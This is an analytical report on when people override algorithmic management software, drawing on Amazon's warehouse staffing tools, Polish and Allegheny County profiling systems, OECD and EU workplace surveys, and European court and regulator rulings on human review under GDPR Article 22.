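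Screeners in Allegheny County were much better placed to make good overrides. They had information from outside the tool, because they could hear the call and open the county records. When the software counted a family's history as zero, they could still read the real history. They knew no more than the Polish clerks about how the tool worked, since it gave them a number without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that an explanation might have discouraged screeners from looking at the original records.

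A Polish clerk could learn facts from the person in front of her, but would have had trouble working out how they should affect the person's profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the law said only that there would be three profiles with different kinds of help. The rules for sorting people existed only inside the tool, so a clerk who thought a profile was wrong had no published rule to prove it.

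De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the screeners' skill and the time they had to inspect the records. The screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired since would do as well. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for errors in Poland. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, policymakers presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country, which suggests that job centres had already been making their own assessments. Lack of time may have mattered more, if clerks had a queue of people waiting.

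That aim of standardisation could also discourage clerks from overriding the software. The county did not expect screeners to follow the score in every case, so setting it aside was part of their job. A Polish clerk who changed a profile, however, was bringing back the variation that the software was supposed to remove. Even without a formal penalty, she might expect to have to justify the change, while a colleague who accepted every profile would have nothing to justify.

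The two workplaces may have differed least in how much authority staff had, because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the mandatory label. They still overrode it in about a third of cases. Catalan prison officials face a similar requirement but reportedly disagree with only 3.2% of RisCanvi ratings. Override rates can therefore differ widely even when the formal steps are similar, and part of the difference may come from how readily the second person approves an override.

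## Case reports: workplaces where overriding was penalised, limited or worked around

Leaked documents and interviews sometimes show what employers told their staff about overriding, which records of overrides seldom include. Some of the most detailed come from Amazon's warehouses. In 2019, Amazon let managers at one warehouse overrule its staffing software but mostly told them not to. In 2026, it was testing ways to make the decisions of newer software binding.

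### Software that moves workers every few minutes

In June and July 2026, Business Insider reported on the newer software, using internal planning documents and Slack messages. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the July report, describes three systems. DOPLERS calculates how many people a warehouse needs and where. Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas during the shift. Right Link Station automatically records when staff in support roles sign in.

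The load-balancing tool uses parcel volumes, forecasts and other operating data to update its recommendations about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the June report. It is meant to reduce the time people spend at stations where work has temporarily run out. For example, if a gap in the flow of parcels left two of six loaders idle while a queue built up at packing, the tool would flag those two to move. Amazon's planners saw particular potential for the tool in loading parcels into carts and containers for onward transport.

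The planners estimated that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so they seem to have valued each saved hour at the full cost of employing someone. Amazon would save that much only if it paid for fewer hours or handled more parcels in the same hours. The company called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

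Some of the saved time may also be time workers use to rest. Managers and planners disagree about who should move a worker from loading to packing, but the worker has to move either way. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, describes how they react to managers' interventions as well as to algorithms.

### What the managers objected to

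Managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in the flow of parcels and recommended staff cuts that didn't match conditions on the floor. Frequent updates make this mistake more likely. Suppose an average of 60 parcels reach a station every three minutes, and six workers can handle that many. By chance alone, 50 or fewer, which five workers could handle, will arrive in about 11% of three-minute periods. Software that staffed the station for the latest count would recommend removing a worker more than 20 times in a ten-hour shift, although the average flow hadn't changed. If it used 15-minute totals instead, it would make this mistake about once in 15 shifts, but it would be slower to detect a real fall in work.

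Engineers can fix that kind of fault, so it justifies overrides only until they do. Another complaint was about facts the software may not have. In a Slack message quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), one manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was 6 foot 3 and weighed 250 pounds, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under 5 feet tall and under 100 pounds.

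If the manager has watched both of them work, this is private information, like the closed street. But he gave their age and size as his reasons, and these are poor guides to how fast each of them works. Amazon could check his claim against records of their work and, if it held up, give the software a separate rate for each worker. That would remove one reason for overriding, but it could make Henrietta's slower pace a fixed part of her record.

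Managers also complained that the system pulled people away from urgent areas and then blocked them from reassigning idle staff. Some workers had no tasks while the various systems finished synchronising, according to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account. Another manager wrote that the automatic moves left parcels circling the warehouse instead of going through the first time. A manager who can see an idle worker and a growing queue already knows what to do without a better forecast, but still needs permission to act.

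Managers had another reason to resist besides better information. According to IT之家, some wanted to keep more people in their own areas to maintain productivity. Suppose moving one worker would reduce output in a manager's area by 20 parcels an hour and raise it in another area by 50. The warehouse would handle 30 more parcels an hour, but the manager's own figures would get worse. If Amazon judges her on those figures, it penalises her for following a good recommendation. Amazon could get the worker moved by making the recommendation binding, or by judging managers on the whole warehouse's output.

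### "Turn it off" and hidden hours

Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement of its automatic staffing controls, a warehouse manager asked on Slack for someone to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. A few minutes later, a product manager replied that the team would disable enforcement for now. Newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account, describes the same exchange. Other managers repeatedly asked Amazon to switch off the controls or let warehouse heads do it.

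The manager had no authority to change the staffing herself and depended on someone in another team who happened to be available and willing to turn enforcement off. Turning it off is also too blunt, because it makes the good recommendations optional along with the bad. If 5 of the 200 updates in a shift are wrong, a manager with an ordinary override can change those 5, while a manager who can only ask for enforcement to be turned off must either accept the 5 errors or make all 200 updates optional.

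Time would be a problem even if she had the authority. Checking 200 updates at one minute each would take more than three hours of a ten-hour shift. The software would have to show her only the moves that mattered, or she would have to check only a few of the updates.

Some managers seem to have used workarounds instead. In an internal document, Amazon acknowledged that some warehouses had more staff than planned, "hid" hours by editing time records and used loopholes in the rules. Editing time records can do more damage than an open override because it also corrupts the data.

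Suppose the software allows six loaders, but the manager keeps eight and records two of them as doing something else. The eight load 800 parcels an hour, or 100 each, but the records show six people loading 133 each. If Amazon uses those records to plan a busier shift with 1,200 parcels an hour, it will assign nine loaders when the work needs twelve. The manager of that shift then has even more reason to hide hours. If the first manager could have overridden the software openly, the records would have shown that it recommended six loaders and that the manager used eight to load 800 parcels an hour.

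Right Link Station might make such edits harder, since it records support staff's sign-ins automatically. If Amazon stops the edits without letting managers keep the two extra loaders openly, its records will be accurate but the station won't be able to keep up.

### Why the planners wanted enforcement

Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best models unless the system enforced limits. They planned to track managers' changes more closely and then restrict how far managers could depart from the recommendations. Shopifreaks quotes one planning document that describes "hard enforcement" as the "end goal for 2026".

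The planners were right that old habits can persist. Even after Zara's managers had software designed to maximise revenue, they kept pricing clothes by how long the stock would last. But managers would also override recommendations often if the recommendations were bad, and the managers' complaints suggest that some were. BGR reported in August 2026 that Amazon had concluded the recommendations couldn't bring the expected benefits if managers didn't follow them. That is true, but following a recommendation helps only if it's better than what the manager would have done.

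Limiting how far managers can depart from a recommendation may work better than removing their choice, as the two-product limit did in the vending-machine experiment. Amazon's equivalent might be a limit of one or two workers per station, with an exception for a night when half the conveyor breaks down.

One of the planners' measures of success for 2026 was a fall in the number of times managers intervened in staffing, which is a target for the override rate. If managers at a warehouse went from 150 changes a week to 50 over a year, Amazon would meet its target whether they had stopped interfering with good recommendations, given up correcting bad ones, or started editing the time records instead.

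### Amazon's reply

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of American warehouses to help managers adjust staffing as volumes changed, and that managers still made the final decisions. According to Amazon, the quoted material came partly from an early planning document, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. UNIAN's *Менеджеры Amazon умоляли Безоса отключить ИИ на складах компании* also reports Amazon's claim that the current software differs considerably from the early test versions.

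Amazon's best point, made by a spokesperson, is that the Slack channel contained only a handful of managers and existed mainly to collect feedback on the pilot. People use such a channel to report faults, so it could fill with complaints even if the software worked well in 99 shifts out of 100. The messages are good evidence that managers asked for the controls to be turned off and that the product team agreed at least once, but they can't show how often this happened or whether most managers agreed with the complaints.

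The claim that managers still decide is harder to reconcile with the test of enforcement. If a manager had to ask a product manager to switch enforcement off, she wasn't making the final decision at that moment. The claim may still be true of most of the pilot, since a company can use the software as advice at most warehouses and test enforcement at a few.

The pilot may be small, but Dagens PS reported plans to bring the load-balancing tool to all of Amazon's robotised fulfilment centres in North America during the year, while IT之家 mentions dozens of fulfilment and sorting centres. Amazon has said that these plans may change. In the reply reported by IT之家, Amazon dismissed the planning document as early but didn't say that it had dropped enforcement as a goal.

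Some retellings exaggerate the dispute. In UNIAN's headline, managers beg Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, to turn off the AI, but in the article they only ask management.

### "Let the train run into the wall"

Amazon had faced much the same problem seven years earlier at its BFI4 warehouse. BloombergQuint reported that a program called AutoFlow recommended where to put workers there. At first it would sometimes assign half an employee to one station and half to another, according to David Glick, a former Amazon executive who supervised its early development.

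In the spring of 2019, executives told the people running BFI4 to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes. Managers could override the recommendations if they saw something go wrong but were mostly told to "sit on their hands". Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He said his team would have done better than the software.

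The managers had a working override and, if Shobe is right, the skill to use it well, but they lacked the authority because their bosses had told them not to use it. Someone who checked only the software's permissions would have missed this. Shobe's claim about his team is one manager's recollection, and he had reason to think well of his own department.

The instruction could still have made sense for Amazon. If managers correct every bad plan before it causes trouble, engineers may never learn which plans were bad. Suppose following AutoFlow reduced one warehouse's output by 5% for three months, and the lessons later raised output by 1% at 20 warehouses of the same size. Amazon would make up the lost output in about three weeks. But the managers at BFI4 would have had three months of lower output, which would have counted against them if Amazon had held them to their usual targets.

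AutoFlow also overreacted at first to modest shifts in demand, and in 2026 managers described a similar problem with the newer software. The problem can recur in a new product even after engineers have fixed it in an earlier one, especially if the new product updates five times as often.

### When an override costs the manager something

IT之家's account of the 2026 pilot doesn't mention Amazon punishing anyone for an override. But closer tracking and a target for fewer interventions give managers reason to expect that overriding will count against them. The effect depends on the size of any penalty and when it applies.

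Suppose a manager gains 10 points in her boss's estimation when an override turns out well and loses 10 when it turns out badly, while following the software costs her nothing either way. She will override whenever she is more than 50% sure that she is right. If each override also costs her a fixed number of points, she has to be surer:

| Extra cost of overriding | How sure she must be |
| --- | --- |
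| None | 50% |
| 4 points for every override | 70% |
| 12 points for every override | She never overrides, even when certain |
| 12 points only if the override turns out badly | 69% |

A small fixed penalty could therefore improve an overconfident manager's results by stopping the changes she is least sure of. A large one also stops the changes she is certain about, which are the ones overrides exist to allow. If Amazon wants managers to be more selective, it can get nearly the same effect as the 4-point penalty by penalising only bad overrides, and a manager who has just watched a conveyor break down will still override the system.

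Penalising bad overrides is difficult because somebody has to decide which ones were bad. If a manager keeps eight loaders when the software recommends six, and no queue forms, her boss can't tell whether the two extra people prevented the queue or weren't needed. He may assume the software was right and penalise her for every override, including the good ones.

Following the software can also lead to a penalty. Shopifreaks points out that Amazon was asking managers to trust software with decisions for which they remained accountable. Suppose a manager loses 10 points whenever her area falls behind, whether or not she followed the recommendation. She will override whenever she thinks this makes falling behind less likely, and under hard enforcement she will lose points for decisions she couldn't change. An employer who takes away the override should also stop holding her responsible for the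 staffing.

### Whether Amazon needs enforcement to measure accuracy

According to an Amazon document quoted by HuffPost and newmoney, nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. If that were right, Amazon would have a reason to stop managers' overrides even if some were good, because it couldn't tell which ones were good until it stopped them.

The claim is partly right, because when the software recommends six loaders and the manager uses eight, Amazon learns what eight people can do but not what six would have done. Similarly, the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model learns the true condition only of the patients she sends for a biopsy.

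Looking only at the recommendations that managers followed doesn't solve this. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Managers change 60 of the wrong ones and 40 of the good ones. Of the 900 they leave alone, 40 are wrong, so the software seems to have an error rate of 4.4% when its real rate is 10%. If managers had instead changed 100 recommendations at random, the error rate among the rest would be about 10%. The size of the distortion depends on how good managers are at spotting errors, which they and the planners disagree about.

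Amazon can measure a good deal without enforcing anything. If the software forecasts 1,200 parcels at the loading area between 3 and 4 pm, someone can count them. The count is imperfect evidence, because a slow packing station upstream may have held parcels back, but it would quickly reveal whether the software mistakes three-minute lulls for quiet afternoons. Amazon can also compare the software's recommendations with managers' reasons for changing them, provided managers can safely be honest.

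Enforcing the recommendations everywhere would leave Amazon without the comparison it needs to show that enforcement is an improvement, because it would never see what managers would have achieved on their own. It could compare this year with last year, but parcel volumes, staff and equipment all change over a year.

Enforcing the software's recommendations at random avoids both gaps. For each shift at a pilot warehouse, a computer could decide, with equal probability, whether the recommendations are binding or managers may change them. On every shift, managers would record the changes they wanted to make. Amazon could then take the moments when managers disagreed with the software and compare shifts where the recommendations stood with shifts where managers changed them. The vending-machine experiment used random assignment in a similar way.

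Amazon should randomise whole shifts rather than single recommendations, because moving two loaders to packing affects both areas and the effects last longer than three minutes. If a warehouse's output typically varies by 10% from shift to shift, Amazon would need about 390 shifts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference. Ten warehouses with two shifts a day could run that many in under six weeks. It would take longer if problems in one shift tend to affect the next, for example through a backlog.

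The trial would also have to count the parcels that missed the last truck, because parcels per worker alone could be a misleading measure of success for Amazon, as sales per hour can be for a shop.

Some overrides should stay available on every shift. A manager shouldn't have to wait for the trial to end before keeping Henrietta away from loads too heavy for her, or clearing people from a station with a damaged conveyor. Amazon could allow these exceptions and count them. If managers used them on most of the enforced shifts, the trial would no longer test enforcement, but Amazon would learn that its managers saw danger, or said they did, far more often than its planners expected.

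## Surveys: what managers and workers report about control over the software

Unlike Amazon's Slack messages, a survey of a representative sample can show how common a complaint is or how common the software is. But it relies on people's own accounts of their workplace, and small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot.

Asking people whether they can override the software shows whether they have permission, but not whether they have used it or what happened when they did. Managers at Amazon's BFI4 warehouse could have said that they were able to override it, but if asked whether they had, many might have said that their bosses had told them not to.

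### What managers told the OECD

Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, describe an OECD survey in which mid-level managers answered for over 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered fifteen kinds of algorithmic management tool. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one, compared with 76% to 81% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen, while European firms most often had three to five.

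These figures don't show how many firms let software make decisions, because the OECD counts tools that only collect data about workers. A program that records workers' hours, for example, makes no decision for a manager to override. Desmarais, in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports that a study for the European Commission found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made, compared with the OECD's average of 79% for its four European countries. The two studies may differ in other ways, but both figures could be right if most firms' software informs a manager who still makes the decision.

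The OECD's brief on the survey gives no figure for how many managers are free to depart from the software's output. The closest result is that 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy to make them. A shop manager might report more autonomy because she no longer needs to ask head office for sales figures before changing a rota, or because she can now approve a generated rota without anyone else's consent, even if she never changes one. Neither answer would show whether her employer lets her schedule four cashiers when the software recommends six.

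Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools also reported at least one problem with them. If both results cover the same managers, at least about a quarter must have said that the tools both improved their decisions and caused problems. The most common complaint, from 28%, was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision. This uncertainty could lead managers to override the software less if they expect to be able to blame it, or more if they expect to be blamed themselves.

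Another 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. These managers lack some of the information they need to override it well. The true share may be higher, because a manager who approves "6 cashiers" every week without asking why is unlikely to notice that she can't follow the reasoning. Concerns were most common in the United States, where firms had the most tools. American firms may use more troublesome tools, or their managers may just have had more opportunities to notice problems.

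American managers commonly said that the software reduced bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to say that it made no difference or increased bias. A manager who thinks the software is less biased than she is may leave its output alone even when she has full permission to change it.

### Whom the firms consulted

Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools. The OECD's list of measures includes a complaint channel, which might help a cashier contest a shift, but also written guidelines, which might not. The figure therefore doesn't show how many workers can contest a decision.

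Managers at 63% of firms said that the firm had consulted workers or their representatives, according to TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, TUAC objects that firms mainly consulted managers rather than other workers. TUAC campaigns for stronger bargaining rights, so it has an interest in showing that consultation falls short, but its objection matters for how to read the 63%. If a retailer asked its 50 shop managers about new scheduling software and none of its 1,000 cashiers, a manager could truthfully say that the firm had consulted its staff, even though it had asked only about 5% of them.

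Workers may give a less favourable account. In a Finnish survey published by the think tank FEPS, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms. Even thorough consultation doesn't give workers the power to override the software. For example, having helped to choose it a year ago doesn't let a cashier change Thursday's rota.

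### How many workers say software directs them

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 70,316 workers in all 27 EU countries, contacting them through randomly chosen mobile numbers. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report the results of this survey, AIM-WORK, in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. Across the EU, 24% of workers said that a device automatically allocated their shifts, and 21% said the same of their tasks. Fewer said that a device set the speed of their work (5%) or that their shifts could be cancelled automatically if their performance score fell too low (7%).

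| Country | Firms with at least one tool, according to managers | Workers with automatically allocated shifts | Workers with automatically allocated tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Germany | 78% | 23% | 22% |
| Italy | 76% | 20% | 15% |
| Spain | 78% | 32% | 30% |

The managers' and workers' answers can both be true. The managers' column covers all fifteen kinds of tool, and a firm counts even if it uses one on only a few of its staff. For example, if ten firms have 100 workers each and eight of them use scheduling software for 30 workers each, then 80% of firms have the software but it schedules only 24% of workers.

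The averages also cover large differences between jobs. Among the examples that Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues picked out, 40% of staff in shops selling cultural and recreational goods had automatically allocated shifts, compared with 11% at petrol stations. These figures are rough because they come from only 77 and 94 people. In health care and manufacturing, software often directed when or how people worked but seldom ranked or rewarded them.

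### When an app delivers a rota

The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, another large survey with randomly selected participants, produced a much lower figure for scheduling. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) that a computer program determined the working hours of 10% of EU employees, allocated tasks to 18% and monitored the performance of 19%.

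The two surveys give similar figures for tasks (21% and 18%) but not for hours (24% and 10%). The samples differ somewhat, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. The Joint Research Centre asked whether rosters or shift hours were "automatically allocated to you via a device", such as a phone or an app. If a manager writes the rota by hand and an app sends it out, a cashier might well answer yes, but he would be less likely to say that a program determines his hours. The question can also miss people, since a cashier might answer no if his manager prints out a software-generated rota and pins it to the wall.

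Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), which draws on the same survey, counts a worker if a program does the job "to either a large extent or some extent". This wording is weak because it groups a worker whose manager rewrites half of the generated rota with one whose manager can't change it.

Workers are badly placed to report how far someone has overridden the software. A cashier, for example, sees only the finished rota. If it lists four cashiers, he can't tell whether the software recommended four or his manager cut the number from six.

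### How much freedom workers report

A few questions in the questionnaire in Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues' report come closer to measuring control. In one, 10% of workers said they "have to follow" automated instructions to complete their work. Others cover whether workers can decide the order, methods and speed of their work, and whether their employer sets their hours "with no possibility for changes".

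Workers who got their shifts, tasks or instructions from software reported very slightly less autonomy and flexibility than others. The correlation with autonomy was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. This accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in autonomy between workers.

This is evidence against the idea that automated scheduling has taken away a freedom most workers used to have, but it doesn't show that they can overrule the software. A cashier couldn't change the rota when his manager wrote it by hand, so automating it may leave his autonomy near zero, as it was before. To detect a loss of control, the researchers would need to look at people who used to decide for themselves, such as the manager who wrote the rota. The figures are also simple EU-wide correlations that don't account for differences between countries, sectors and occupations.

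Some employers combined every type of practice the researchers considered: monitoring workers' location, monitoring their computer use, directing their work with software and evaluating it with software. The 2% of workers with such employers reported clearly less autonomy and more stress, but these employers might have been strict before they bought any software.

Eurofound found that employees with automated scheduling generally reported more job strain, meaning that the demands of the job exceeded the support and freedom it offered. Among people in strained jobs, however, scheduling software was associated with slightly better health and well-being than the strain alone would predict, though the effect was only marginally significant. One possible reason is that some workers find a software-generated rota more predictable than a manager's. If so, workers could prefer the software even if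 they can't override it.

### People who work through online platforms

The most striking figures about loss of control come from a narrower group, people who work entirely online through platforms, for example as programmers or translators. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* describes a survey of 3,830 of these workers in 15 countries, run with the European Labour Authority. The researchers used a convenience sample, taking the participants they could reach instead of drawing them at random. They aimed for 300 to 500 people per country and got about 255 on average. They wanted to study working conditions in detail, since other surveys had already estimated how many platform workers there are.

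In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), 43% of the participants worked under "comprehensive control", which combined close monitoring, rankings, penalties and little choice of tasks. Another 29% had less monitoring but also little choice of tasks. The combined 72% isn't quite the share who couldn't override an algorithm, because on some platforms the client assigns the task. Depending on the group, between 20% and 27% said that their platform immediately suspended or closed accounts for work below its standard, but this doesn't measure penalties for refusing a task.

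Eurofound's results for platform workers can't show how deeply digital systems shape working life across Europe, although *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), an article by CEC European Managers, a federation of managers' associations, presents them that way. Only about 3% of workers earn anything through platforms, according to Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, and platform work is the main job of about a fifth of those. Time tracking affected 78% of the platform workers in Eurofound's sample, but only 37% of EU workers in general said their employer digitally monitored their working hours.

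### Asking about use

None of the eight questions on algorithmic management in the AIM-WORK questionnaire is about whether a worker has ever overridden the software or contested a decision. Most results from these surveys concern who works with the software or how people feel about it.

| What people answered | What the answer leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| A device automatically allocates my shifts | Whether a manager edited them first |
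| A program determines my hours to some extent | Who decides the rest |
| I have to follow automated instructions | Whether I sometimes depart from them anyway |
| I can decide the order of my tasks | Whether software suggests an order at all |
| I can't follow the software's logic | Whether I ever tried to overrule it |

Whether workers are required to follow the software's instructions can be a poor indicator of whether they do. Many of Alibaba's packers would presumably say that they have to follow the algorithm, but they sometimes choose a bigger box than it recommends.

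A better survey would first ask managers whether they had disagreed with the software's rota. Suppose 1,000 shop managers answer questions about the past month. Of these, 900 are allowed to edit the rota, and 400 of the 900 thought at least one rota was wrong. Only 100 of the 400 changed it, and in 60 cases the change survived the next run of the software. A survey about permission would find that 90% of managers can override the software. A survey that asked only who had changed a rota would find 10%, a figure that is low partly because it counts hundreds of managers who saw nothing to change. Among the 400 who thought a rota was wrong, 25% changed it and 15% made a change that lasted.

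The 300 managers who disagreed but left the rota unchanged would be the most useful people to question. If most of them had run out of time, an extra hour in the week would help more than a simpler rota. If they feared a reprimand, the employer could remove the penalty. Some might say they couldn't think of a better rota, so leaving it alone may have been sensible.

Surveys need separate questions for workers, because most workers can contest a schedule but not change it themselves. A researcher could ask a cashier whether he had objected to a shift, whether anyone with the power to change it replied before it started, and whether he got fewer hours afterwards. A cashier who never objected may have been happy with his shifts, or may have kept quiet because he saw a colleague treated badly for complaining.

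Even these questions would record only what people believed about the software. A manager may wrongly believe a rota was bad, and she may misremember what she checked, as the pilots in the simulator experiments did. Researchers could reduce both problems by asking about the most recent disagreement and comparing the answer with the company's log, which would show the original rota, her change and how many customers came.

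## Court rulings and regulators' findings: when human review was judged real

Court rulings and regulators' findings are some of the best evidence of what human reviewers do. Courts can order an employer to prove that staff review the software's decisions, and data protection authorities can send inspectors to look at the screens, whereas employers' answers to surveys go unchecked. But most of the cases concern taxi and delivery platforms that someone had complained about, so they can't show how often human review is only a formality. Judges also rule on what each side has proved, which can differ from what happened.

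### What counts as a real review

Most of these cases concern Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The law firm Hogan Lovells' guide *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

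Human review therefore matters both before and after a decision takes effect. A person who reviews the decision beforehand can override the software, and if that review is real, the decision isn't solely automated and the ban doesn't apply. If an exception allows an automated decision, the person affected can ask for a review afterwards, which can only undo what the software has already done. The Dutch authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers both kinds of review.

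Under European guidelines, a real review must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as summarised in Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023). Under the final guidance of the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reviewers should also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The authority's own notice, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warns that time pressure and unclear systems can affect a review.

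According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft went further by also requiring reviewers to use their authority to overrule the algorithm when the case warrants it, so a reviewer who has full permissions but catches none of the algorithm's errors would fail the test.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In March 2021 an Amsterdam court ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, software detected possible fraud, and two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021) says the argument was mostly about whether these decisions were solely automated. The court accepted that people had made them.

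The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this work was much more than a symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. Three of the four drivers won, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

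Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) puts the result more strongly, as a finding that the reviews were only symbolic. The difference matters because a firm could carry out real reviews and still lose if it kept no record of them. The first court seems to have accepted a description of the procedure, while the second wanted evidence that people had followed it.

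Four drivers' files alone could hardly have shown whether a reviewer was checking the software's fraud flags or approving them all. Suppose 5% of the flags are wrong and a perfect reviewer rejects only those. She would still confirm all of four randomly chosen flags about 81% of the time, and her decisions would then look the same as those of a reviewer who approved everything. To tell the two apart, a court needs records of many cases, including those where the reviewer disagreed with the software, or evidence that the reviewer investigated, such as messages to drivers and facts the software didn't have.

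The court also ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind its decisions. Uber resisted, citing trade secrets, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Personnel Today. None of these rulings settled whether the drivers had committed fraud. They are evidence of how Uber reviewed its software's decisions, but give little indication of how many of those decisions were wrong.

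### Who gets the next trip

On the same day, the court decided two related cases about what Uber and Ola, another taxi platform, had to tell drivers about their software. The drivers had asked about the systems that matched them with passengers and set fares, and about the fraud probability the software assigned to each driver. Metikoš notes that the court granted most of their requests.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions* quotes a press release from Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that supported the drivers. According to the release, Uber had to disclose how it used automated decisions and profiling to share out work among waiting drivers. Ola had to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud scores to allocate work and fares.

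The court held that drivers had a right to an explanation only of solely automated decisions with serious effects. By ordering an explanation of how Uber allocated trips, it treated a form of automated prioritisation, choosing which driver gets the next trip, as such a decision. That choice determines the income of a driver paid by the trip. A cashier on a fixed weekly wage would have a much weaker case if software told her to stock shelves before working at the till.

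The companies had to state the factors in a decision and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. They could keep some details secret but couldn't withhold the explanation entirely. Metikoš welcomed this requirement but criticised its limit to solely automated decisions. In many workplaces an algorithm does most of the decision-making before a person makes the final decision, and the workers affected would want an explanation too. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in such a case in 2020.

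### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. A bank then decided whether to lend. According to a Dutch senate paper, Eerste Kamer (2025), the court ruled that producing such a probability automatically is already an automated decision under Article 22 if the final decision depends mainly on it, even if a human makes that final decision.

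The test depends on how much the person relies on the score, which is difficult to observe. Suppose a manager closes the accounts of 97 out of 100 couriers whom the software scores as likely fraudsters. She may be copying the score, or she may have read the files and found that the score was nearly always right. An override rate of 3% fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require comparing cases with similar facts but different scores.

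The faulty Allegheny child-welfare scores accidentally provided such a comparison, which suggested that the displayed score wasn't decisive. American screeners aren't subject to the GDPR, but a European employer could collect similar evidence by hiding the score in a random sample of cases and checking whether reviewers' decisions changed.

### A courier's score and a dead man's account

Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery platform Glovo. The 2021 fine was €2.6 million, according to Conformally. Wikilabour (2021), an Italian labour-law site, reports that Foodinho had no procedures for couriers to get human intervention, give their view or contest the algorithms' decisions. Those decisions included excluding some couriers from opportunities to work.

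The second case began after a courier died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while delivering for the company. His account then received a message about its deactivation. The authority's inspectors went through the platform's screens with company staff, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records what they found.

A person had deactivated the account to stop anyone else from using it. The employee had the authority to close the account but, much like the Polish clerks with their 22 answers, had to choose from a fixed list of reasons. The list didn't include death, so the employee chose "other", and the system sent the standard message. Foodinho first told the authority that the system had sent the message automatically by mistake, and later attributed it to human error.

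Couriers accused of fraud got an email giving them six days to reply, and Foodinho suspended their accounts in the meantime. Staff considered any reply, and couriers who didn't reply got a termination letter. A courier who earned €60 a day and took all six days to reply would lose €360 before staff read his defence, even if they then accepted it.

In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861. An expired document or too much cash in hand could trigger a block. The notices went out automatically, though staff checked any documents couriers sent in reply. Reviewing every block in advance, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 9,000 hours a year, the work of roughly five full-time employees.

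The findings about Foodinho's "excellence score" are more relevant to scheduling. The score combined four measures over the last 28 days of use, with weights that varied by city. In Florence, orders delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work in the busiest slots for 17% and missed slots for 5%.

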